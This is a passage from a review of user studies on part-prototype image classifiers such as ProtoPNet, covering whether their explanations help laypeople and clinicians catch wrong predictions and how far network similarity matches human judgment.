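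Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) give the most detailed criticism of HIVE in *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*. They object that HIVE covered only two part-prototype networks on one dataset and relied on fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each option means. They add that the rectangles around matched regions can include parts of the bird the network did not respond to. Their main complaint is that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid the scores, and so did not follow the model's own process.

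The objection about ratings hardly affects the agreement results, which depend only on whether people accepted or rejected a prediction. Sorting by class is also close to what ProtoPNet does, since it scores each species almost entirely from that species' own prototypes. The hidden scores and the rectangles are real problems. With the rectangles, a person who compares the wrong part of the bird may reject a good match or accept a bad one.

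Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE used class labels to measure the quality of prototypes, even though nothing indicated that participants could tell 200 species apart. But participants never saw those labels. The researchers needed the labels to score the answers, because a test of whether laypeople can catch errors has to compare their answers with the truth.

Davoodi and colleagues' own test asked people to guess which class the model had chosen. They used ProtoPNet and four later variants, trained on CUB, a set of car photographs and seven classes of cats and dogs from ImageNet. For each photograph, they took the network's ten highest-scoring prototypes from any class. They kept the photograph only if the network would have given the same answer from those ten alone. Participants saw each prototype paired with the photograph, in order of score, with an outline around the region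 that had responded most strongly. Each pair came with a class number and a relative confidence, which was 100 percent for the top prototype and proportionally lower for the rest.

Across 607 such explanations, participants correctly guessed the model's choice 96.0 percent of the time for ProtoPNet and between 85.4 and 92.9 percent of the time for three of the variants. They were correct only 48.8 percent of the time for ProtoPool, in which several classes share each prototype.

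A participant could get most of these answers right without looking at the pictures. The class numbers and confidences let a participant add up the evidence for each class, much as ProtoPNet does, and the instructions hinted at this method by describing the AI's decision as based on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. The filter removed the photographs for which ten prototypes would have given a different answer from the full network. ProtoPool's result fits this account, because participants saw three class numbers beside each of its prototypes and so had no simple sum to do. The filter also removed a much larger share of the photographs for ProtoPool, which gave its original answer from ten prototypes for only 12 percent of the CUB photographs.

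People do far worse when they have to rely on the pictures. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), participants saw ProtoPNet's explanations for the two most probable species, without the class probabilities, and guessed which one it had predicted. They were right 51.5 percent of the time, not significantly better than chance. Accuracy rose to 62.1 percent with a variant that illustrates each prototype with several patches instead of one. This test was also harder because the two leading species are often difficult to tell apart. Still, the gap between these results and the 96 percent in Davoodi and colleagues' study suggests that their participants learned the model's choice mostly from the numbers.

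### Predicting a model and judging it

Even a perfect score on such a test would not show that people can catch errors, because Davoodi and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it matched the model's answer, whether or not that answer was true. In their format, the toy network's mistake over water would appear as four pairs. The patch of sea, with a confidence of 100 percent, and the gull's head, with 15 percent, would have the gull's class number. The crow's head, with 52 percent, and its wing, with 15 percent, would have the crow's. The totals are 115 for gull and 67 for crow, so a participant would guess "gull" and get the point, although the bird is a crow.

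Their test is better suited to ruling models out. If people can't work out a model's answer even when they see the scores, as often happened with ProtoPool, its explanations are hard to follow. But someone checking a classifier's predictions already has the answer and needs to know whether to believe it. HIVE's own results show how much these two abilities can differ, since Grad-CAM's users could often identify which species the model had wrongly chosen without being able to find the correct one.

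*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both how well people predict an AI's decisions and how well they make their own decisions with its advice. Participants saw photographs of meals and explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content exceeded some percentage. The explanations showed either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognized. The 183 people who guessed what the AI would decide were right 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. Other participants made their own decisions about the meals with the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 63 percent of the time with the similar meals and 48 percent with the ingredient lists, a 15-point difference that did not appear in the guessing test.

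An explanation can make people better at predicting a model's output but worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others only its predictions, which were the same for everyone. Participants who saw a simple formula with two inputs best predicted the model's price. But in the first experiment, those who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This disadvantage essentially disappeared in a later experiment that included a note saying these apartments were unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment itself. A full ProtoPNet explanation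 contains far more detail than a two-input formula, so restoring the scores that HIVE removed might make the model easier to predict without making its mistakes easier to catch.

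## Do other studies, including studies with doctors, find the same?

Unlike HIVE, a few studies had people judge predictions both with and without an explanation, using either separate groups or the same people for both conditions. The rest compared one explanation with another, which can show that one is better but not that either helps people more than having no explanation.

### Heatmaps and similar photographs

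In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople to accept or reject the labels that an ordinary 34-layer network gave to photographs. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, and the others judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds. Before each question, everyone saw a short definition of the predicted class and three training photographs of it. The question showed the photograph, the label and the network's confidence as a percentage.

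One group had nothing else to go on. Three groups also saw a heatmap. It came from Grad-CAM, from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the predicted class) or from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object in any photograph and has no access to the classifier. A fifth group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network encoded most similarly to the new one. In the pool of test images, the network had classified a third correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly so that the network would misclassify them. The share of correct judgments was:

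| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the most conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three most similar training photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on either dataset. A heatmap of the most conspicuous object did about as well as Grad-CAM, although it contained no information about the network. These results suggest that HIVE's Grad-CAM users would have judged single predictions at least as well without the heatmap.

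Similar photographs raised accuracy by 3.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 4.5 points on dogs. On ImageNet, the photographs often exposed a mistake. For example, when the network labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, they showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Dog breeds are harder because the closest photographs of the wrong breed may look almost exactly like the dog, and a layperson then takes the resemblance as confirmation. If people saw the three kinds of image equally often, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, more than any of the five groups scored on dogs.

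The results differ when most predictions are correct. Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs in the full datasets. They compared people with a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8 percent of the time, and people who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 percent of the time. People who saw heatmaps were right up to 88.8 percent of the time. Even the heatmap of the most conspicuous object helped, so part of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object. On dogs, people shown similar photographs did best, at 82.9 percent, and were the only group to beat the rule, which scored 81.1 percent.

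So the same photographs lowered accuracy on dogs when most labels were wrong and raised it when most were right. This would happen if the photographs made people more willing to accept labels, and the researchers did find that most explanations had that effect. The weighted figures are fragile, however, because they depend heavily on just 50 images. Those 50 represent all the images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence, which make up 71 percent of the dog dataset.

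Knowing how the explanations work didn't seem to help much. Eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning also judged labels for ImageNet photographs. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0 percent of the time, and the six who used similar photographs were right 76.7 percent. Both figures are close to those for laypeople, but the groups were too small to establish much, and no experts judged the labels without an explanation.

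### Matching patches between photographs

A second study, by some of the same researchers, used explanations closer to ProtoPNet's. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built two classifiers that compare patches of a new photograph with patches of training photographs. Each classifier finds the 50 training photographs most similar overall to the new one, re-ranks them by their five best pairs of matching patches, and predicts the most common class among the top 20. The user sees up to five of the photographs from that class, with boxes around the matched patches. Unlike ProtoPNet, which learns a fixed set of prototypes, these classifiers search the whole training set each time.

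The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each combination of method and dataset. As before, they accepted or rejected labels with the confidence on display. They also saw example photographs of the predicted class, six for each bird species in CUB and three for each ImageNet class. One group received no explanation. Another saw the five most similar photographs used by a simpler classifier that compares only whole images. The network had classified half of the test photographs correctly. The results for CUB were as follows, with some of the acceptance and rejection rates worked out from the published averages and d′ calculated as for HIVE:

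| Explanation | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Average accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 1.05 |
| Similar photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 1.35 |
| Matched patches, first version | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 1.04 |
| Matched patches, second version | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 1.17 |

The people in the first row judged birds from a few photographs of the predicted species and a confidence score, which is close to the comparison that HIVE lacked. They averaged 65.5 percent, higher than any group in HIVE's agreement task on CUB, including the ProtoPNet group at 59.8 percent. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because HIVE hid the confidence score and this study admitted only people who got a perfect score on a short test. Still, people may do at least as well with photographs and a confidence score as with ProtoPNet's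 explanations.

Matched patches improved on that baseline by 2.1 and 4.2 points. In a cleaner test, the researchers showed other participants the same kinds of predictions and photographs without the boxes. For the first version, accuracy was 64.1 percent without the boxes and 67.6 percent with them. For the second, it was 65.7 percent without them and 69.7 percent with them. Pointing out which parts match therefore seems to help people judge birds more than the photographs alone do. This is the best evidence for the kind of explanation that part-prototype networks provide.

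On ImageNet, however, the boxes made no significant difference. People without any explanation did best, at 81.6 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for similar photographs and 77.2 and 78.9 percent for matched patches. Similar photographs did help on ImageNet in the 2021 study, which is more reliable on this point because everyone in it judged the same network's predictions. In 2022 each group judged a different classifier, and some classifiers may make more obvious mistakes than others.

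The d′ values also lead to different conclusions than the averages. Similar photographs produced the highest sensitivity but also made people so lenient that they accepted two-thirds of the wrong predictions. With a neutral threshold, their expected accuracy would have been about 75 percent, ten points higher than it was. Leniency lowered accuracy by almost five points for people without an explanation and by about two for people shown the second version of matched patches. Roughly half of the second version's 4.2-point lead over no explanation thus comes from greater caution and half from a better ability to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. This split is approximate because the groups judged different classifiers and the acceptance rates combine many people. In HIVE, by contrast, leniency lowered accuracy by less than a point for users of Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet.

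Caution helps less when mistakes are rare. If people kept the same acceptance rates but each classifier were wrong only as often as on the full set of CUB test photographs (14 to 17 percent of the time), they would judge 87.1 percent of predictions correctly with similar photographs, 83.0 percent with no explanation and 80.5 percent with the second version of matched patches. Only the people shown similar photographs would do better than if they accepted every prediction. About 90 percent of accepted predictions would be correct in all three cases, so the explanations would hardly affect how reliable an accepted prediction was.

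Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the accuracy when the classifier decides the cases in which it is confident and people decide the rest. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points over the classifier alone. On CUB, the average gain was 0.02 points, and the largest was 0.77 points, with the second version of matched patches.

### Close matches and typical examples

Similar photographs may mislead people because of how the classifier selects them. If it mistakes a crow for a gull and then retrieves the gull photographs most similar to that crow, they will be the darkest and most crow-like gulls in the training set, which make the mistake look reasonable. In one case from the 2022 study, two classifiers mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the most similar photographs accepted the wrong label, and all three who saw matched patches rejected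 it.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested a remedy. Their 98 participants judged a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, a southern Indian script that was meant to be unfamiliar to them. Each person saw 36 digits, half of them misread, each with three training examples of the predicted digit. One group saw the examples that most closely matched the new digit, while the other saw typical examples. The method for finding typical examples makes an average image of each digit from the median of every pixel, then looks for training images that resemble it in the regions that matter most for recognizing the digit.

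People rated how correct each reading was on a scale from 1 to 5. Typical examples lowered the average rating for misread digits to 2.49, compared with 2.83 with close matches, but barely changed the rating for correctly read digits (4.33 compared with 4.35). Participants who saw typical examples also judged more digits correctly (70 percent compared with 65 percent) and spent less time on each one (12.9 seconds compared with 15.7). They did not trust the system more or find the explanations more helpful.

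ProtoPNet may benefit from something similar. It learns its prototypes in training, before it receives the new photograph, so it can't select unusually crow-like gulls to support a wrong prediction. That might be one reason HIVE's participants rejected more wrong predictions with ProtoPNet than with the other methods. But no one has tested this, and nothing in ProtoPNet's training requires a prototype to come from a typical member of its class. Ford and Keane's study also had no group without examples, so it can't show whether either kind of example was better than none.

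### Newer tests in the style of HIVE

*EPIC*, which adds prototypes to ordinary trained networks, reports its own version of the agreement task, with 60 people for each dataset and 20 questions per person. In the CUB study, participants accepted 61.1 percent of the correct predictions and rejected 29.4 percent of the wrong ones. The paper describes this as significant confidence in correct predictions combined with difficulty in spotting mistakes, but participants accepted wrong predictions more often (70.6 percent) than correct ones. Their average accuracy was 45.3 percent, which is worse than guessing. On ImageNet, it was 54.2 percent.

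The type of prototype may explain the poor result on birds. EPIC illustrates each of the network's internal channels with the training images that activate it most, whichever class they belong to, so, as with ProtoTree, a user who sees a matching wing can't assume that it belongs to the predicted species. The developers also list results for InfoDisent, an earlier method that also finds prototypes in a trained network's channels but replaces the network's final stage. Its users accepted 80.7 percent of correct predictions on CUB and rejected 42.7 percent of wrong ones. The average, 61.7 percent, is close to ProtoPNet's result in HIVE. Neither method's results include a comparison group without explanations.

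In other recent tests, including those in *ProDG* and EPIC, participants did not judge whether the network was right. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) replaced photographs of prototypes with pictures from an image generator, which is useful when the training data are private. Participants saw an input image and two explanations, one built from classes that strongly activated the network and one from randomly chosen classes, and picked the better match. They chose the first kind 73 percent of the time on ImageNet and less often on CUB. The paper compares this with 57 percent for EPIC, but EPIC's participants had the harder task of telling the network's two most probable classes apart.

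*DisParQ* (2026) describes another test inspired by HIVE, in which 120 participants looked at examples of a prototype and predicted where the network would find the same part in a new image. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high with the proposed method as with PIP-Net, a newer part-prototype network, and 2.1 times as high as with a third method. Like the guessing test by Davoodi and colleagues, this test measures how well people predict what the network will do, not whether they can catch its mistakes.

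### Doctors and other clinicians

Clinicians might do better than laypeople because they can compare an explanation with what they know, and the largest improvement in any of these studies does come from a medical one. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested a prototype network that sorts EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity, into six classes, such as seizure. Its prototypes are whole recordings instead of parts, and some represent cases between two classes.

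Eight people completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them an expert in reading EEGs. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. Some had the network's help the first time and the others had it the second time, which largely cancels out the effect of practice. Average accuracy was 47 percent without help and 71 percent with it, and every participant improved significantly. With help, they also took longer over each recording, 32 seconds instead of 25.

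The help consisted of a similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the six classes. Someone could have ignored the prototype, copied the class with the highest bar and still improved. Agreement between participants rose from 47 to 62 percent, but it would also rise if they all followed the same advice. Barnett and colleagues did not include a condition with only the bar chart, and they don't report separate results for recordings the network misread. The study shows that the complete system helps non-experts, but the prototypes' own contribution is unknown.

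*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) did separate the two. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart: first without help, then with an adapted ProtoPNet's estimate, and finally with its prototypes and heatmaps as well. The researchers simplified the network so that four prototypes accounted for an average of 80 percent of its reasoning, which avoided the long explanations that HIVE's participants faced.

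The average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation as well. About 85 percent of the total improvement came from the estimate. The further gain of 1.4 days was not statistically significant. Based on the ten individual changes that Nicolson and colleagues list, the 95 percent confidence interval for the explanation's effect runs from a 4.5-day reduction in error to a 1.7-day increase. Practice could also explain some of the gain, since everyone went through the stages in the same order.

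The explanation's effect varied widely between clinicians. Six became more accurate with it, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. Ignoring the estimates was a mistake, because the model's average error was 9.4 days, lower than the group's average at every stage.

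These clinicians under-relied on the model more often than they over-relied on it. When shown the explanation, they failed to move toward a better estimate about twice as often as they moved toward a worse one. This is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias. Estimating age by eye was also unfamiliar to them, since sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart. Several found it hard to relate the highlighted regions to how they would judge an image. Explanations did not significantly change their trust in the model or how often they followed it, though their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly.

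Radiologists in a third study did show signs of relying too much on the model. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to judge how likely lung nodules were to be malignant. Five of them did this daily. The radiologists saw a model's prediction for each of 36 nodules, and about half of the predictions were wrong. For 12 nodules they saw only the prediction. For another 12 they also saw scores for features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is or how sharp its edge. For the last 12 they saw the prediction, these scores and an example image for each feature.

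The radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation when the model was right, but when it was wrong, they were less accurate with the full explanation than with the prediction alone. Showing them the scores without the images made little difference in those cases. Their confidence in the model's wrong predictions also tended to rise as they saw more explanation. The example images may have made wrong predictions more persuasive, much as similar photographs did for laypeople judging birds.

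This evidence is weak, however. Gallée and colleagues present accuracy and confidence only as box plots, without exact figures or significance tests. Each type of explanation was shown with a different set of nodules, and the model was wrong on only six nodules in each set, so one or two difficult cases could have produced the difference. The radiologists also had to work from a single flat image instead of the full three-dimensional scan, which may have made them more willing to accept advice.

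Even if the effect is real, the explanations could still help overall. The model was right about 93 percent of the time in earlier tests, not half the time. At that rate, the explanations would make radiologists less accurate overall only if they lowered accuracy on wrong predictions by more than 13 times as much as they raised it on correct ones. Accuracy isn't the only concern, though, because missing a cancer can do far more harm than ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan.

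### Which findings recur

People accept many wrong predictions whichever explanation they see. On CUB, they accepted between 54 and 67 percent of them in HIVE's main agreement studies, between 47 and 67 percent in the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, and 71 percent with *EPIC*. People who saw no explanation in the 2022 study accepted 59 percent, which is in the middle of this range. Explanations are therefore not the main reason people accept wrong predictions, although some make it worse. Other studies also find that Grad-CAM doesn't help people judge single predictions, at least when half or more of the predictions are wrong.

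Whether prototypes help is less clear. The matched patches in the 2022 study improved judgments of birds but not of everyday objects, and the prototypes in the ultrasound study had no clear average effect. Example images work best when, after a wrong prediction, they look visibly different from the new image. That depends on how different the classes look to the user and on whether the examples are typical of the predicted class or chosen because they resemble the new image.

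The effect of expertise is harder to assess, because none of these studies gave the same medical images and explanations to both specialists and laypeople. Radiologists who had daily experience with lung nodules were apparently still persuaded by explanations of wrong predictions. The sonographers had professional experience but no training in the exact task, and they often ignored advice that was better than their own judgment. A person's accuracy relative to the model may matter more than their profession. Someone who is much less accurate than the model gains most by following it, while an explanation meant to help catch mistakes helps most if the person can recognize them.

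## Do people and prototype networks agree on what looks similar?

A ProtoPNet explanation consists of pairs of image patches that the network treats as similar. Someone using it to check a prediction judges whether the patches in each pair look alike. This can help only if the network's similarity scores roughly match people's judgments. Any mismatch is a similarity gap. The network may give a high score to two patches that look nothing alike, or a low score to two that look the same.

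Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the explanation makes sense only if the images that look similar to people are the same ones the network treats as similar. If a birdwatcher says a bird is a woodpecker because its head looks like the one in a field guide, a companion can follow the reasoning because both see the resemblance. But if a network matches the same two heads for a different reason, the companion would have to understand the vectors behind the match, which come from the part of the network that remains opaque.

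### Why a close match can look wrong

Nothing in ProtoPNet's training refers to human perception. If the backbone encoded every region of every gull photograph as one vector, and every region of every crow photograph as another, distant vector, each gull prototype would match every part of every gull perfectly. The clustering loss would be zero, the separation loss would be very low, and the network would classify all the training photographs correctly. But it would match a gull's head with a gull's foot as closely as with another gull's head. Real networks don't go this far, but neither loss penalizes them for encoding a gull's head and foot alike.

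Davoodi and colleagues point out that a network can classify a photograph correctly even when the match to its prototypes is poor, as long as the photograph is closer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of the other classes. They trained TesNet, a later variant of ProtoPNet, on seven classes of cats, dogs and similar animals, with only one prototype per class. It classified about 88 percent of the photographs correctly, even though the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched.

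The way the network displays a match can also mislead. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues point out in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* that each region's vector depends on a much larger part of the photograph than the patch shown. Two matched patches may therefore look different because the resemblance lies partly outside them.

Their examples show both kinds of mismatch. One ProtoPNet prototype shows the neck of a rusty blackbird, but its best match in other photographs was sometimes the neck, sometimes the beak and sometimes the eyes. A prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. The other kind of mismatch appeared when a photograph of a western grebe, a waterbird, was changed in ways that would not stop a person from recognizing the same bird. When it was cropped to the head, two of the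 three closest prototypes belonged to other species. When it was rotated by 25 degrees instead, one of the closest three was a patch of background from another species. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common such mismatches are.

### A head that matched a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues tested each direction of the gap with a separate experiment, using three ProtoPNets that they had trained on CUB with different backbones. In the first experiment, they chose a correctly classified photograph and one of the prototypes that matched it best, such as a bird's head. They then looked for a small change to the pixels that would make the following quantity as large as possible:

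average similarity at a new place − average similarity at the original place

No color value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. The search took 40 small steps, each in the direction that increased the quantity fastest, and altered only the patches involved. In the example that gave the experiment its name, the head prototype matched the bird's head before the change and its stomach afterward, with a higher score. The network still classified the photograph correctly, so a person could not have detected the problem from its answer.

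The attack was tested on 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two networks. It targeted the five best-matching prototypes in each photograph and counted as a success if at least one moved to the chosen place. It succeeded on 99.5 percent of the photographs with an 18-layer backbone and 93.0 percent with a 34-layer one. These rates would be lower if all five prototypes had to move.

Adversarial training, which exposes a network to this kind of noise while it learns, reduced the success rates to 34.0 and 27.0 percent. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8 to 56.3 percent for the smaller network and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent for the larger one.

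Someone has to compute this kind of noise for a particular network and photograph, and deep networks in general are vulnerable to it. The experiment shows that a very high similarity score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance, but it gives little idea of how often the score and visible resemblance disagree in ordinary photographs.

### A cue that the pictures did not reveal

The second experiment was more realistic. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail, which leaves traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked half of the 200 species in CUB at random, heavily compressed their training photographs at a quality setting of 20 percent, and left the others unchanged. A similar difference between species could arise by chance if a dataset's photographs came from several sources.

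They then took test photographs of the affected species and compared the network's response to the compressed and original versions, which look almost identical to a person. In the examples they present, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply when they removed the compression. Different prototypes also ranked highest, so the network gave a different explanation for each version.

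The effect on accuracy shows how much the networks had come to rely on compression:

| Backbone | Test photographs compressed as in training | Original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the 100 unaffected species were the same in both tests, so the whole drop came from the other 100 species. Those species make up about half of the photographs, so accuracy on them must have fallen by about twice the overall drop, or 63 to 72 percentage points.

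The explanations did not reveal that compression was a confound. For a compressed photograph, they paired parts of the bird with similar-looking parts of other birds, which is what a user would hope to see. A patch of a compressed photograph contains traces of compression, but the user has no cue to look at those instead of the feathers. A heatmap would probably do no better, because compression affects the whole photograph rather than a region it could highlight.

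Hoffmann and colleagues consider the gap less serious for birds than for medical images, because people can easily spot a flawed explanation of a bird image. People can spot a head matched to a stomach, but the flawed explanations in their own compression experiment looked sensible. They are right that medicine carries a greater risk. If most scans of sick patients came from one hospital, a network could learn that hospital's scanner noise and present matches to it as signs of disease.

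Randomly compressing training images, regardless of species, was an effective remedy. Accuracy on the original photographs was then between 76.3 and 77.7 percent, close to that of networks trained without compression. The scores also became much steadier, though some differences remained. But the developer has to know which cue to randomize, and the explanations contained no hint of it.

### How people rated the matches in HIVE

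In HIVE, which used ordinary photographs, Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to its matching region, from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar), and compared these ratings with the network's similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. This low correlation is consistent with the near-chance performance of ProtoTree's users.

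The results for ProtoPNet are harder to interpret. *Supplementary material for “HIVE”* reports rank correlations of −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement task, and concludes that there is a gap between the network's similarity judgments and people's. At first sight, the negative correlations suggest that people and the network actually disagreed.

The negative correlations probably mean that people and the network tended to agree in both tasks, and moderately so in the agreement task, though the tendency was too weak to rule out chance. The supplement describes the result as "no significant negative correlation", which suggests that agreement would have produced a negative number. That would make sense if the researchers represented the network's judgment by rank, with 1 for the best match and 10 for the worst, because high ratings from people would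 then go with low rank numbers.

The p-values also reveal how little data went into the calculation. The usual test of a rank correlation ρ based on n data points uses the statistic

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

With n = 10, this gives −0.73 for the distinction task and −1.72 for the agreement task, which correspond to the published p-values of 0.49 and 0.12. The ten points are probably average ratings for the ten ranks. With so few points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.87 (strong agreement) to 0.16 (slight disagreement) for the agreement task, and from −0.76 to 0.45 for the distinction task.

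So HIVE failed to show that people agree with ProtoPNet, which is much weaker than showing that they don't. Participants made about 4,000 ratings in the agreement task alone, which provided far more information than the calculation used. Analyzing individual pairs could have given a much more precise answer.

The ratings do show that people based their decisions on similarity. ProtoPNet's users gave prototypes an average rating of 2.9 when they judged the class correct. When they judged it incorrect, the average was 2.0 in the agreement task and 2.1 in the distinction task. In ProtoTree's agreement task, the averages were 2.4 and 2.0. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood how the model reasons, since they chose the class whose prototypes looked most like the photograph.

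The distinction task may also show a gap between how people and ProtoPNet judge similarity. ProtoPNet had used its similarity scores to classify every photograph in that task correctly. People who apparently applied the same rule by eye chose the right species only a little more than half the time. Part of the difference may come from seeing similarity differently, but participants also didn't have the model's weights and had a tiring number of pairs to rate.

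### Good prototypes with poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues measured people's opinions of prototypes and of matches separately. They tested six part-prototype networks and ACE, a method that finds recurring image patches by grouping the internal encodings of a trained classifier. The photographs came from the same three datasets as in their guessing test. Participants had to answer all seven practice questions correctly to qualify. The researchers also mixed in questions with known answers to catch careless responses.

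In the test of prototypes, participants saw two prototypes at a time, each outlined on its source photograph. They chose the better one, both or neither. A good prototype had to cover relevant parts of the object and nothing else. Participants were told to imagine someone pointing to the outlined region and saying, for example, that the object was a bird because of that part.

The test of matches followed the same format. Each option was now a prototype together with the region that it had matched in a new photograph, and participants chose the option in which the two regions were conceptually closer, or both or neither. The researchers used the prototypes that mattered most for the network's decision, because less important ones might have no counterpart in the photograph. ACE makes no predictions, so its pairs were simply two patches from the same group. Participants accepted the following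 shares:

| Method | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% |

People found about two-thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes acceptable but judged only two-fifths of its matches to be similar. TesNet and ProtoTree had much better prototypes, but their matches were not correspondingly better. A network can evidently learn a clear picture of a beak and still match it to something that doesn't look like a beak. Developers who illustrate a paper with only a few attractive prototypes therefore leave out the harder problem, which is finding matches that look similar to people.

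The newer networks did little or no better on matches than ProtoPNet, the oldest of the six. TesNet scored only 2.6 points higher than ProtoPNet. If the seven methods appeared equally often among the 1,984 comparisons, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.9 points, so the two are effectively tied. The other four networks scored lower than ProtoPNet. TesNet also came first and ProtoPNet second in a separate experiment in which people had to pick one of the two options.

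The share of ProtoPNet's matches that are wrong may be lower than the roughly 60 percent these figures suggest. Participants always saw two options side by side, and some may have picked only the better one when both were acceptable. The study also had no human benchmark, such as pairs in which a bird expert had marked the same part on two birds of one species. Laypeople might have called many of those pairs dissimilar too, because of differences in pose and lighting. The result is still more informative than HIVE's correlation, because it rests on far more data and all seven methods scored low.

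It also helps explain why people struggle to catch errors with these networks. A poor match is a useful warning only if it is much more common when the prediction is wrong. The results for the three datasets aren't split into right and wrong predictions, but the networks were right at least 70 percent of the time in almost every case. Many of the poor matches must therefore have come from correct predictions, so a user who rejected every prediction with a poor match would reject many correct ones.

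Sinhamahapatra and colleagues also found that people can identify a class from a set of prototypes without finding each prototype useful. Fifteen people played a game of "Guess who?" in which they saw prototypes and chose the class from ten options, including airliner, mosque and toaster. They were right 98 percent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 percent with ProtoTree. But when they saw each prototype with its class and said whether it was useful for identifying the class, only 27 percent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 percent of ProtoTree's got a unanimous yes.

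Agreement among all 15 people is a strict standard, and many other prototypes may have satisfied most of the group. The guessing game was easy, because a single patch showing part of a wing is enough to tell an airliner from a toaster, even if the other nine patches show runway. ProtoTree's low score is unsurprising, since most of its prototypes help to sort several classes. The game did not involve matches with new images, so the 98 percent result is compatible with the low similarity figures that Davoodi and colleagues found.

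### Explaining what a prototype stands for

Some researchers accept the network's measure of similarity and try to describe it better, for example by showing users whether color or shape drives a match. LucidPPN, one of two such methods described in *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025), separates a prototype into simpler visual features so that users can see how much color contributes. This should reduce the ambiguity about color, but such explanations can only include features that their designers thought of. In the compression experiment, LucidPPN could show that color mattered little and still leave the user unaware of the compression.

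ProtoConcepts, the method introduced in *This Looks Like Those*, illustrates each prototype with several patches. If all of them show red heads of different shapes, the user can infer that the color matters. This was the variant that helped people guess which of two species the network had chosen, so part of the gap between people and networks comes from presentation. But people still made many mistakes, and additional patches may only reveal that a prototype has no single meaning.

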